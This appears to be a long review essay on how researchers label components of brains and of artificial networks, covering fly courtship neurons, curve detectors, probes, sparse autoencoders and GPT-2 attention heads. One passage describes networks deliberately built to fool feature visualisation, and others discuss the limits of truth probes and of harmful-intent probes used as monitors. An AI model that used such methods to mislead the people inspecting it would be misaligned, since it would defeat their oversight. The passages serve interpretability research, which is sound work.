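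When a manipulation changes behaviour, it is hard to attribute the change to the targeted cells. A current of 10 microamperes in MT biases judgements towards the local cells' preferred direction. Cicmil and Krug report that raising the current to 80 microamperes removed the bias and made the monkeys worse at the task overall, presumably because the current reached cells with other preferences. Current can also travel along fibres to connected areas. Katz and colleagues raise this possibility about an earlier experiment in which stimulating LIP did influence decisions.

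Light gives more precise control, but only over which cells are excited directly. *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex* reported that making one V1 neuron fire in a resting mouse caused widespread excitation among its neighbours. *Feature-specific inhibitory connectivity augments the accuracy of cortical representations* found that activating a group of V1 cells with the same preferred orientation had opposite effects on the surrounding network depending on the size of the group. An effect measured with one group size may therefore not hold for a larger or smaller group. The effects of silencing spread too, and the lesions of motor cortex in rats may have changed V1 through other areas.

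Stimulation also produces artificial activity, since no picture makes a cluster of cells fire together at 200 pulses per second. When a current has no effect, later stages may be unable to use the pattern, which could be why monkeys need thousands of trials before they reliably detect weak stimulation outside V1. This worry is smaller for a result like Salzman's, in which the artificial spikes moved behaviour in the direction the tuning predicted at 29 of 30 sites, because a meaningless pattern would be unlikely to do that.

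Most of these monkeys did only one or two tasks, with their heads clamped and their eyes on a fixed point, and the experimenters had matched the display to the cells. The label "depth cell" could come from testing a monkey on too few judgements, just as "Donkey Kong transistors" came from testing a chip on too few games. Cicmil and Krug add that negative results rarely get published, so the literature probably makes the agreement between tuning and role look better than it is.

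### Twenty-three cell types in a courting fly

Fruit flies allow a much broader test, because geneticists can silence the same type of cell in one fly after another and let the flies behave freely. At least 57 types of lobula columnar (LC) and related neurons form part of a bottleneck between the fly's visual system and the rest of its brain. All the cells of one type send their fibres to one small cluster of nerve endings. This layout suggests that each type is a separate channel, and researchers have often assigned each one a single feature and a single behaviour. LPLC2 cells respond to looming objects and trigger an escape take-off. LC11 cells respond to small moving spots and contribute to freezing. LC10a cells help a male follow a female.

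Cowley, Calhoun and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping model units to visual neurons reveals population code for social behaviour*, silenced 23 of these cell types or closely related pairs of types, one at a time, by blocking the cells' signals to other neurons. They put each male in a small chamber with a female, filmed both flies and recorded the male's song, which he makes by vibrating a wing. They recorded 459 pairs of flies, including 75 in which the male had no cells silenced.

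Males with LC10a or LC9 silenced often failed to start chasing, while those with LC6 or LC26 silenced chased more persistently than normal males. Silencing any of six types, including LPLC2 and LC11, changed the balance between two kinds of song. But silencing a single type never produced deficits like those of a blind fly. The 23 types can be silenced in more than eight million combinations, so the team built a model in which they could try them.

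The model is a neural network in three parts. A convolutional network processes what the male sees. Its output passes through a layer of only 23 units, one for each silenced type, and a further network turns those 23 numbers into behaviour. Cowley and colleagues trained it with a method they call knockout training:

1. They reconstructed the male's view from the tracked positions of both flies, as a simple grey image of the female on a white background. The network received the last ten frames, about 300 milliseconds.
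2. They assigned each of the 23 units to a cell type. At this stage the assignment was arbitrary, since all the weights were random.
3. For a moment from a fly with type $k$ silenced, they fixed the activation of unit $k$ at zero. For a normal fly they left every unit on.
4. The network predicted the male's forward, sideways and turning speed and the probability of each of three kinds of song.
5. They compared the prediction with what that fly had really done, adjusted all the weights to reduce the error, and repeated this over about 11.6 million examples.

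If $u(x)$ is the list of 23 activations for the view $x$, $m_k$ is a list of ones with a zero in place $k$, and $D$ is the last part of the network, the prediction is

$$\hat b=D\big(m_k\odot u(x)\big),$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry.

Training gradually makes the arbitrary assignment meaningful. Suppose only LPLC1 cells in real flies carry information about the female's size, which affects how fast the male walks. In males without LPLC1, walking speed then doesn't depend on her size. If another unit in the model also carried this information, the model's predictions for those males would be worse. Training therefore moves information about size into the LPLC1 unit and out of the others. In simulations with a known answer, the method recovered both the activity and the contribution of each cell type, as long as silencing that type changed behaviour.

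The network was trained without neural recordings, so Cowley and colleagues could use recordings to test it. They recorded from five of the cell types in head-fixed males that watched moving spots and an artificial female. The network's matching units predicted about 35% of the response variation that a perfect model could have predicted, and did better than networks with the same design trained without the knockouts.

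The labels mostly did not hold inside the model. Almost no unit tracked a single property of the female, such as her size, position or the direction she faced, although a weighted sum of all the units tracked each property well. Most units affected several behaviours, and each behaviour depended on several units. When only the female's size changed, switching off ten units did not alter the model's forward speed, but switching off the other 13 altered it greatly. Removing any one unit had little or no effect on how well the model predicted a normal male's behaviour, so testing units one at a time would have missed most of this.

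Even units for cells with well-established functional labels contributed to courtship. The LPLC2 unit responded to large females, as expected of a looming detector, but it also helped set the male's walking speed.

A wiring diagram of the fly's brain provides separate evidence for this. Of the cell types that send signals to these LC types, 60% connect to two or more of them, as do 56% of the types that receive their signals. Many LC types also connect directly to one another. The diagram comes from a female, so it may lack connections that matter for courtship in males. In behavioural experiments with real flies, *Visual recognition of the anteroposterior female body axis drives spatial elements* found that courtship depends on several populations of these cells. This supports the need for many types, but the paper describes the populations as independent, not as sharing a code.

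The features may be less widely shared than they appear. When Cowley and colleagues used a weighted sum of all 23 units to predict each recorded cell type, the figure of 35% rose to about 65%. This suggests that the information needed to match a cell type was often in the model but partly in the wrong units. Some of the mixing inside the model may come from this imperfect assignment rather than from the fly. Differences between a courting male and a male clamped in front of a screen could also explain part of the mismatch between the units and the recorded cells.

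The loop between behaviour and input also complicates these experiments. A male with LC9 silenced spends less time near the female, so he sees her small and far away more often than a normal male does. The model has to separate the direct effect of silencing the cells from the effect of this different view. Cowley and colleagues suggest showing silenced and normal males identical scenes in virtual reality. The most important test, silencing the combinations of cells identified by the model in real flies, has not yet been done.

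This experiment covered only one behaviour, and the answer could differ for others. Cowley and colleagues think that escape from a predator may rely on a few channels read out separately, because it has to be fast. LPLC2 cells connect directly to the giant fibre, the neuron that drives the escape take-off. The label "looming detector" may accurately describe the input these cells give the giant fibre but omit what they do when a male is following a female. Names based on behaviour can be just as incomplete. *Social state gates vision using three circuit mechanisms in Drosophila* reports that subtypes of LC10, the class known for its part in male courtship, also shape aggression in females.

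## Artificial networks: labels from examples and probes

Cowley and colleagues could switch off any combination of units in their model, but nobody has done the same in flies. Researchers who study an artificial network for its own sake can experiment directly on the system they want to understand. They can read every weight and activation, and the same image always produces the same activations. They don't have to account for anaesthetics, eye movements or electrodes that pick up only the most active cells.

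These networks also contain parts that resemble V1 cells. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* notes that first-layer units in networks trained to classify photographs often respond most strongly to one orientation and one spatial frequency. One such network is InceptionV1, which Google researchers built in 2014 to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. According to *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1*, the network's Gabor filters almost always come in pairs with opposite signs, because a single filter misses edges at some positions and its negative detects them. Units in the next layer tolerate shifts in position, much like Hubel and Wiesel's complex cells.

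Even with full access to a network, experimenters have to choose which pictures to try. InceptionV1 takes in about 150,000 numbers per picture, so they can test only a tiny fraction of the possible pictures, and a label still depends on the ones they chose. An image classifier is also not an agent, because its answer to one picture doesn't affect which picture it receives next.

### How a component gets its label

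The simplest way to label a unit is to run many inputs through the network, sort them by how strongly they activate the unit, and look for what the top ten or so have in common. Hubel and Wiesel searched much the same way, with far fewer stimuli.

Researchers can also make the input themselves. Starting from random noise, a program works out how each pixel affects the activation of unit $k$ and changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it:

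$$x\leftarrow x+\eta\,\frac{\partial f_k(x)}{\partial x},$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. After many steps, $x$ is a picture that activates the unit very strongly. This method is known as feature visualisation, and Franke and colleagues used a version of it on mouse neurons.

Language models, which predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, can write the labels. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of a smaller language model, GPT-2 XL. They gave GPT-4 excerpts of text with a neuron's activation on each token, and GPT-4 wrote a short description of what seemed to activate the neuron. GPT-4 then predicted the activations from the description alone. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) explains that the description is scored by the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

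With a probe, the researcher picks the label first, then trains weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

is close to 1 when the property is present and close to 0 when it is absent. Here $h$ is the list of activations in a layer. The label then belongs to $w$, which is a direction, or a particular mixture of units, and not to any single unit.

A sparse autoencoder finds directions without a list of properties to start from. It re-expresses a layer's activity as a large number of features, few of which are active at a time:

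$$a=\max(0,\,Wh+c),\qquad \hat h=b+\sum_i a_i d_i.$$

Training adjusts the numbers in $W$, $c$, $b$ and the directions $d_i$ to keep this cost low:

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\beta\sum_i a_i.$$

This is nearly the same as Olshausen and Field's sparse code, with a layer's activity in place of a patch of a photograph. There are usually many more features than units, so one unit's responses to several unrelated things may separate into several features. Someone still has to label the features, usually from the examples that activate them most strongly.

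### Ten units that detect curves

The best-tested label in an artificial network is probably "curve detector", which applies to ten units in 3b, an early layer of InceptionV1. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) divides the label into four claims: that the units respond to curves themselves rather than to something that tends to accompany curves; that they respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures; that they have no meaningful second function; and that together they cover every orientation. Most of these claims describe in detail what the units respond to.

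Feature visualisation always produced curves for these units, even when the program rewarded variety. Photographs were harder to interpret. Many of those that activated one unit, 3b:379, most strongly were of clocks, so a researcher who looked only at the top examples might have called it a clock detector. Multiplying each activation in the previous layer by its weight to 3b:379 showed that the curves in each picture had driven the unit.

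Nick Cammarata then sorted more than 800 pictures by hand without seeing the unit's activations. He classed each as a curve, an imperfect curve, a curve more than 45° off the unit's preferred orientation, or unrelated. The strongest activations came almost entirely from curves. Some pictures he had classed as unrelated also activated the unit, and the previous layer's contributions suggested that many of them contained faint curves he had missed. That may be true, but this reasoning favours the label because it uses the unit's own inputs to decide whether a response was an error. The colleagues who disagreed about the snake and the garden hose could disagree about these pictures in the same way.

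The tuning tests are more convincing because they don't depend on anyone's judgement of a photograph. When the researchers rotated a picture that excited one of the units, that unit's response fell along a bell-shaped curve while the response of the unit for the next orientation rose. They also drew curves of varying orientation and radius. The best drawings raised the activation as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Straight lines, which are curves of infinite radius, produced a partial response over a narrow range of orientations. Angles also produced a partial response when either arm lined up with the preferred curve, and the response grew as the researchers rounded the corner.

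In the same drawings, some barely visible changes in a curve moved the activation by several standard deviations, so the label predicts the general pattern of responses much better than the response to a particular picture.

Evidence about readout from V1 is scarce, but in InceptionV1 anyone can inspect the outgoing weights. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports that the next layer uses the curve detectors to build units for circles, spirals and curved surfaces. A curve detector also receives strong positive weights from simpler curve detectors arranged along the curve it detects.

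*Curve Circuits* (2021) tested this account of how InceptionV1's curve detectors work. One of the researchers used only the account to set the weights of a small network by hand, then compared its units with the natural ones on artificial curves. The handmade units responded roughly as the natural ones did across a range of radii and orientations, though they handled changes of colour and texture less well. Nobody could test Hubel and Wiesel's wiring scheme this way, because nobody could build a cat's V1 to their specification. The comparison shows that the researchers understood how the response arises, but it doesn't measure how much InceptionV1's choice of category depends on that response.

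Olah and colleagues describe a unit that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs, which have no visible common element. In the layer after 3b, Cammarata and colleagues found a unit that seemed to be a curve detector with odd responses at two other angles, until photographs showed that it responded to the tops of cups and pans. Other labels are only approximately right. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes units that respond to fine texture on one side and smooth areas on the other. They often fire at the boundary of an object, but also where the texture changes without a boundary.

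The ten curve detectors also left gaps in the range of orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find features that respond to curves at orientations between those of the known units. The label "curve detector" was accurate, but for some orientations it applied to a combination of units rather than a single one.

### Where the strongest inputs mislead

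Unit 3b:379 fires in 11% of cases, mostly very weakly. To see why this matters, suppose a hypothetical unit labeled "curve detector" fires for 110,000 of a million image patches.

| Activation | Patches | Patches with a curve | Share of the unit's total activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 700 | 665 (95%) | 4% |
| Medium | 14,100 | 8,460 (60%) | 37% |
| Weak | 95,200 | 9,520 (10%) | 59% |
| None | 890,000 | 17,800 (2%) | 0% |

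Curves appear in 95% of the patches that activate the unit strongly, but in only 17% of all the patches that make it fire. The unit also does not fire for about half of the curves. A test on five top examples and five random patches would rarely reveal either problem, because in about 81% of such tests the random patches would contain no curves and produce at most weak activations.

Cammarata and colleagues met a milder form of this problem. Strong activations of 3b:379 are so rare that most curves seem to fall among the cases where it fires weakly or not at all, which they put down partly to labelling errors. They proposed weighting each case by its activation $a$, so that a strong response counts for more:

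$$\text{share}=\frac{\int a\,p(a)\,q(a)\,da}{\int a\,p(a)\,da},$$

where $p(a)$ is how often the activation occurs and $q(a)$ is the proportion of those cases that contain a curve. For 3b:379, curves and imperfect curves make up 55% of the total on this measure. For the invented unit, the figure is 32%.

Which number is right depends on the readout. Some layers of InceptionV1 pass on only the largest activation in each small area. Such a layer would mostly discard the invented unit's weak responses, and "curve" would be a good description of what it passed on. A layer that added up thousands of weak activations would receive a signal mostly unrelated to curves.

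The top examples can also change with the collection they come from. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied BERT, a 2018 language model that turns each sentence into 768 numbers, and treated each number as a neuron. In questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meanings of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with dates and described historical events. In novels, they described characters taking documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of bags and clothes.

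Neuron 221 was typical. Two people looked for a pattern in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set contained the sentences that most activated a neuron or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the neuron sets and 14% of the random sets. But neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text. And when Bolukbasi and colleagues replaced the single neuron with a random mixture of all 768, both people found a pattern 82% of the time.

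This last result weakens the case for functional labels the most, because if a random mixture of neurons produces patterns as easily as a single neuron does, a pattern is hardly evidence that the neuron has a function. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the patterns to BERT giving similar sentences similar numbers, so that the sentences furthest out in any direction tend to resemble one another. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of the space of possible activity, so the extreme sentences differ between collections.

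Some neurons do carry information that holds across different kinds of text, although far less than it appears from a single collection. The share of sentences containing a given word rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation for 27.0% of word-neuron pairs in the novels and 22.7% in the Wikipedia passages. For 5.9% of pairs, it moved in the same direction in both collections, about twice the rate expected if the trends in the two were unrelated.

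Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended testing labels on several collections, and some later work has done so. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied neurons that raise the probability of one specific next token. Each neuron's top examples came from at least two sources in a large mixture of text. The paper argues that such neurons are also less prone to the illusion because they tend to promote the same token whatever the context. That seems reasonable, since their label describes an effect on the output and doesn't rest only on what the top sentences have in common. The paper accepts that a neuron could still activate most strongly in only one kind of text.

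Synthesised pictures don't depend on a choice of image collection, but they can also mislead. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, repeat an example of a neuron that responds to random static. A program that searches for the neuron's ideal picture may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like static. Leavitt and Morcos warn that a striking picture can make people feel they understand a neuron whether or not it represents the neuron's usual behaviour.

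Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks designed to produce misleading feature visualisations. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that distinguished photographs from synthesised pictures and routed the two differently. A unit could then respond to feathers in photographs while its feature visualisation showed a doughnut or the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on photographs fell only slightly, from 69.1% to 68.7%.

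Such a circuit is unlikely to occur in an ordinary network, so they also tested an unaltered InceptionV1. They chose its final layer, where each unit's correct label is known because the unit stands for a category. If the synthesised picture for "cat" shows what the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. Through the first two-thirds of the network, its activations were about as different from those for cat photographs as the activations for photographs of unrelated things were. The similarity rose only in the last third.

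They also proved a limit on what such pictures can guarantee. Suppose someone knows the inputs that produce a unit's highest and lowest activations, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$, and uses them to make a prediction $D(x)$ for every other input. Some other unit $f'$ has exactly the same extremes and yet, for at least one input,

$$|f'(x)-D(x)|\ge\frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}.$$

Always guessing the midpoint does no worse than this. The theorem is about the worst case, though, and a unit from a trained network may be far more predictable. For example, photographs and drawings confirmed what the synthesised pictures suggested about the curve detectors. Geirhos and colleagues advise using feature visualisation to come up with labels, but not to confirm them.

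### Descriptions written by a language model

The OpenAI project produced mostly poor labels by its own measure. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) reports that the average score was 0.15 and only about 1,000 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons scored above 0.8. Descriptions written by people also scored poorly, so GPT-4 was not the only problem. Many neurons may not have a short description.

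In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested a random sample of 300 neurons from those with the best descriptions, which scored at least 0.8. They had a language model write sentences containing words that fitted each description, and the neuron fired for 64% of those words. They also searched a large body of text for whatever made each neuron fire, and the description covered 50% of what they found.

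One neuron had the description "days of the week". In the test sentences, it fired for a Wednesday but not for a Thursday, and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. Within the sample, a higher score from GPT-4 was not associated with better results.

Huang and colleagues explain how a bad label can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron fires only for "2000", and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". GPT-4's score depended on ten excerpts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. The top five all contain "2000", which fits. The mistake can come to light only if one of the random five contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand does, the chance is

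$$1-(1-0.001)^5\approx0.5\%.$$

The invented curve unit responds to more than its label describes, and this neuron responds to less. A test that uses only top examples and a few random ones doesn't reveal either error.

When Huang and colleagues paired descriptions with randomly chosen neurons, the match was close to zero, so the real pairings contained a good deal of information. Their test also counted any activation above zero as firing, so the weakest response counted as much as the strongest. Someone who thinks later layers depend mostly on strong activations would consider the test too strict on the descriptions.

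Vague wording makes some descriptions hard to test. More than 30% of the OpenAI descriptions contain the phrase "related to", and if a neuron is said to respond to "pizza and related food items", it is hard to say what would count as an error. Other descriptions name a general category and then a special case, such as sentence-ending punctuation, "specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether a question mark should activate the neuron. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium for these descriptions.

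### What a probe can and can't establish

A probe that identifies a property with 97% accuracy may not show that the network represents that property. The probe may have learned to do the task itself during training, using little more from the network than the identity of each word.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by training probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to identify each word's part of speech from 45 possibilities. For comparison, they also gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so that "dog", for example, was always number 17. These labels are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can get them right only by memorising each word's label. They called the probe's accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random labels its selectivity.

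| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally accurate on parts of speech, but the large one could learn almost anything, so its accuracy shows little about ELMo. The choice of measure also affects which layer one would label. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

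*Probing via Prompting* (2022) pointed out a flaw in the control. Probes were substantially less accurate on the random labels when they used a network with random weights than with a trained one, so accuracy on these labels doesn't depend only on the probe's capacity. Low selectivity may therefore mean that the network makes words easy to tell apart, rather than that the probe is too powerful.

Researchers still use probes, often with controls designed for the task. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trained probes on networks that had learned simple formal tasks, such as tracking whether a running count is odd or even. On that task, the probes were right at least 99.97% of the time, while probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at 50%. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to separate internal states that led to success from those that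 didn't. The states came from different positions in a model's written reasoning, and some positions succeeded more often than others, so a probe could have scored well by detecting the position alone. All 50 main probes beat a control that could use only the position. Both results favor probes because they rule out particular ways of scoring well for the wrong reason.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, says that high selectivity indicates that the network "genuinely encodes the target property". That is fair if "encodes" means only that the information is present. In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested whether networks use such information. They removed the directions in BERT's activity from which a linear probe could read a property, then measured how much BERT's word predictions suffered. How well a probe could read a property did not predict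 how much removing it harmed the predictions. A probe can therefore be accurate and selective but still identify something the network doesn't use.

Probes can also fail on unfamiliar inputs. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested probes trained to tell true statements from false ones. The probes did much worse when the statements contained a "not", which suggests that they had learned something that only correlated with truth in the training examples. In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Lennart Bürger and colleagues traced this failure to two directions, which they could then label more accurately. One distinguishes true from false statements in general, while the other reverses when a statement is negated. Training on both kinds of statement produced a probe that generalised much better.

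### Labels for sparse features

Sparse autoencoders seemed likely to solve the problem of units with several meanings. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied one to a small language model, and people found the resulting features much easier to interpret than the model's neurons. The researchers also checked some labels over the full range of activations. One feature responded very selectively to Arabic script when strongly active, but less so when weakly active. The curve detectors show the same pattern.

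But a sparse feature can have gaps that its top examples don't reveal. David Chanin and colleagues described one kind in *A is for Absorption* (2024). A feature that seemed to indicate words beginning with "s" failed to fire for some of them, such as "short", because a more specific feature for that word fired instead. Training encourages this because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active feature than for two. Olshausen and Field's sparse code should produce similar gaps. The label "begins with s" is correct for most words, but when the feature doesn't fire, the word may still begin with "s".

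Two studies in 2025 compared sparse features with ordinary probes. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested both on 113 datasets, including cases with few examples, wrong labels, or test inputs that differed from the training inputs. Sparse features sometimes did better on a particular dataset, but adding them to a set of standard methods gave no consistent improvement. A team at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe on the model's raw activity remained almost perfect on unfamiliar kinds of request. Probes restricted to a few sparse features fitted the training data but did clearly worse on these unfamiliar kinds.

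These comparisons set a high standard for sparse autoencoders, because an ordinary probe learns from labelled examples of the property it has to detect, while a sparse autoencoder learns its features without labels. A sparse autoencoder can also find features that belong to no single unit, such as the missing curve detectors. The results mainly count against assuming that a sparse feature reliably detects the property its label names.

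### Judging automated labels

A large language model has too many parts for people to label by hand. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built a system that automates more of the labeling than the OpenAI project did. It uses Claude Opus 4.1, a language model from Anthropic, to form hypotheses about a component, design experiments, look at the results and revise the hypotheses. The components were mostly attention heads, which at each token gather information from earlier tokens. To test the system, the team used six published studies in which people had already worked out what the relevant heads do. Another model, GPT-5, judged whether the system's descriptions matched those findings.

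The matches were fairly good, but the system did no better overall than a single request to Claude with a fixed set of results. More seriously, the published answers were not always reliable. One study had labelled a head in a small language model a "previous-token head", meaning that it gathers information from the token just before. The system's experiments didn't consistently support this. When the team tested the head on 150 excerpts of varied text, it gave the most weight to the previous token in only 42% of them. That is far more often than chance would produce in a passage of any length, so the label has some basis, but it describes the head much better on the original study's prompts than elsewhere.

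In other cases, Claude may have already known the answer. In one of the six tasks, a sentence mentions Mary and John going to a store and then breaks off after "John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Without any experimental results, Claude could list the relevant heads and their published functions from memory. To test whether it was relying on memory, the team mixed varying amounts of noise into the experimental results. Claude's descriptions got much worse once noise made up more than about 70% of the mixture, so it did depend on the evidence to some extent. With less noise, they changed little, which could mean either that Claude remembered the answer or that it could still make out the pattern.

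Haklay and colleagues then proposed a test that doesn't require a correct answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly alter what the model predicts. A head has one set of weights that determines which tokens it attends to (KQ) and another that determines what information it passes on (OV). The team exchanged each set separately and defined the distance between two heads as

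$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2)=\tfrac12\Big(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}}+\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}}\Big),$$

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the predicted probabilities changed. They then checked whether heads with the same label were closer to one another than to heads with other labels. The score runs from −1 to 1. In the five tasks they tested this way, groups made by human experts scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and random groups between −0.28 and −0.18. The system's groups averaged close to zero.

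The experts' groups scored higher than the random ones every time, so their labels correspond to something in the model. But a score of 0.02 or even 0.21 means heads with the same label are only slightly more interchangeable than heads with different labels. This may be partly because two heads can do the same job in different layers, where the information arrives in a different form, so exchanging their weights disrupts both. The score also doesn't depend on the wording of the labels, so a group of heads would get the same score whether it was labelled "copies the name" or "detects edges".

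## Artificial networks: labels tested by changing the component

Exchanging two attention heads shows whether they do the same job, but not what the job is. Researchers can test a specific functional label by ablating the unit it describes. If the unit is a "cat detector" in the full sense, the network should get worse at recognising cats without it. Ablation changes exactly the component they chose, unlike a drug or an electric current in a monkey's brain.

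### Removing selective units

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether the units that are easiest to label are also the most important. For each unit they found the category of picture that produced the highest average activation, $\mu_{\max}$, and compared it with the average for all the other categories, $\mu_{\text{rest}}$:

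$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}.$$

A unit whose activation averages 8 for cats and 2 for everything else scores 0.6. A unit that responds only to cats scores 1.

The researchers tested a small network that reads handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network that sorts small photographs into ten categories (the CIFAR-10 collection), and a 50-layer network trained on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. They set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much worse the network did on new pictures. In the digit network, a unit's selectivity had almost no rank correlation with the damage from removing it (0.095). In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of that correlation came from the early layers, and the later ones showed no relationship. In the ImageNet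 network, selective units were also no more important than the rest.

The experiment also found that networks differ in how much they depend on single units. Removing units did more damage to networks that had memorised pictures with random labels than to networks trained on correct labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled pictures, the five that did best on new pictures were less affected by the removal of units than the five that did worst. Removing one unit from a network that has learned its task well may therefore reveal little about that unit, whatever its functional label.

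Overall accuracy can hide the effect of removing a cat detector. If a network has 1,000 equally common categories and its accuracy on cats falls from 70% to zero, its overall accuracy falls by only 0.07 percentage points. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) therefore measured accuracy for each category separately. Removing a single unit tended to cause significant damage to a few categories, while accuracy on other categories often rose enough to hide the loss. A unit's selectivity was a reasonably good predictor of its importance to particular categories. This partly supports the claim that a unit's label describes its role in the network, but as Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out in *Selectivity considered harmful*, the category that suffered was not always the one the unit preferred.

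Redundancy is also a problem, because removing one of two units that do the same job may change nothing, as with Cummins's kidneys. Rana Ali Amjad and colleagues tested for this in 2018 by removing many units together. Their results for single units agreed with those of Morcos and colleagues, but their results for groups suggested that selectivity does help. Leavitt and Morcos describe the benefit as mild.

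### Training a network without selective units

Leavitt and Morcos got around redundancy by changing the training instead of the trained network. If a network has learned to rely on selective units, removing one shows what happens to a network built around that unit. It can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units in the first place. They added the average selectivity of all the units, $\mu_{SI}$, to the quantity that training minimises:

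$$\text{loss}=-\sum_c y_c\log\hat y_c-\alpha\,\mu_{SI}.$$

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, where $y_c$ is 1 for the correct category and 0 for the others, and $\hat y_c$ is the probability the network assigns to category $c$. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive one rewards it.

The experiments used an 18-layer network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, with 20 repeats for each setting. Penalizing selectivity with $\alpha=-1$ reduced its average from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. With $\alpha=-3$, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as in the ordinary network. In a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, cutting selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only two percentage points. On Tiny ImageNet, rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested, eventually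 to about 25%.

The penalty might have spread the same selectivity over mixtures of units instead of removing it. To check, the researchers searched for the mixture with the highest possible selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty increased, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed, so some selectivity may have survived there in mixtures.

These results show that a classifier can work well without highly class-selective units, but such units may still contribute in a network that has them. Selectivity may also matter only early in training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that it is important for learning during the first passes through the training pictures, an effect that a test on the finished network would miss.

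None of this is direct evidence against the label "edge detector". An edge detector should score low on class selectivity, because cats, lorries and frogs all have edges. Morcos and colleagues caution that they measured selectivity for categories, not features. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 study by Jumpei Ukita in which removing units with strong orientation selectivity harmed classification more than removing units with weak selectivity. So "responds to one orientation" may be a better guide to a unit's importance than "responds to cats", although neither label specifies what the unit contributes.

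### How an attention head works

Several experiments on a single component can show how a label passes one test and fails the next. The best-documented case is an attention head in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The model has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Researchers call this head L10H7 because it is head 7 in layer 10, counting both from zero.

At each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and every head adds something to it. The head's output at token $D$ is a weighted sum over that token and the earlier tokens $S$:

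$$\text{output}_D=\sum_{S\le D}A_{DS}\,W_{OV}\,x_S,\qquad A_{DS}\propto e^{\,x_D^{\top}W_{QK}x_S}.$$

Here $x_S$ is the residual stream at token $S$. The matrix $W_{QK}$ sets the attention weights $A_{DS}$, which add up to 1, and $W_{OV}$ sets what the head passes on. Scaling factors are left out.

After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A token's probability is proportional to $e$ raised to its logit, so a name whose logit is 3.56 higher than another's is about 35 times as likely.

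### "Negative name mover"

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied the name task that Haklay and colleagues later gave to Claude. After a clause about Mary and John going to the store, the model has to complete "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". GPT-2 small ranked the correct name above the other name 99.3% of the time, and its logit for the correct name was 3.56 higher on average. The researchers traced most of this ability to 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, and others use this at the end of the sentence to steer attention away from "John". Three "name mover" heads then attend to "Mary" and raise its logit.

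To find the heads that affect the output directly, they ran the model on a sentence but replaced what one head sends straight to the output with what it had sent for a sentence of the same form with three unrelated names. Doing this to the name movers reduced the correct name's lead. Doing it to L10H7 and another head, L11H10, increased the lead, so these two heads normally reduce it.

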